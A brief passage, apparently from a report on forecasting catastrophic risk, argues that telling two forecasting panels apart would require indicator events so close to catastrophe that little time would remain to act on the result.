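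Adding later indicators would test more of the forecast. But to tell the two panels apart with confidence, the tree would need events so close to a catastrophe that, whichever way they resolved, the probability of catastrophe would be near 0 or 100%. By then, there might be little time left to act on the result.
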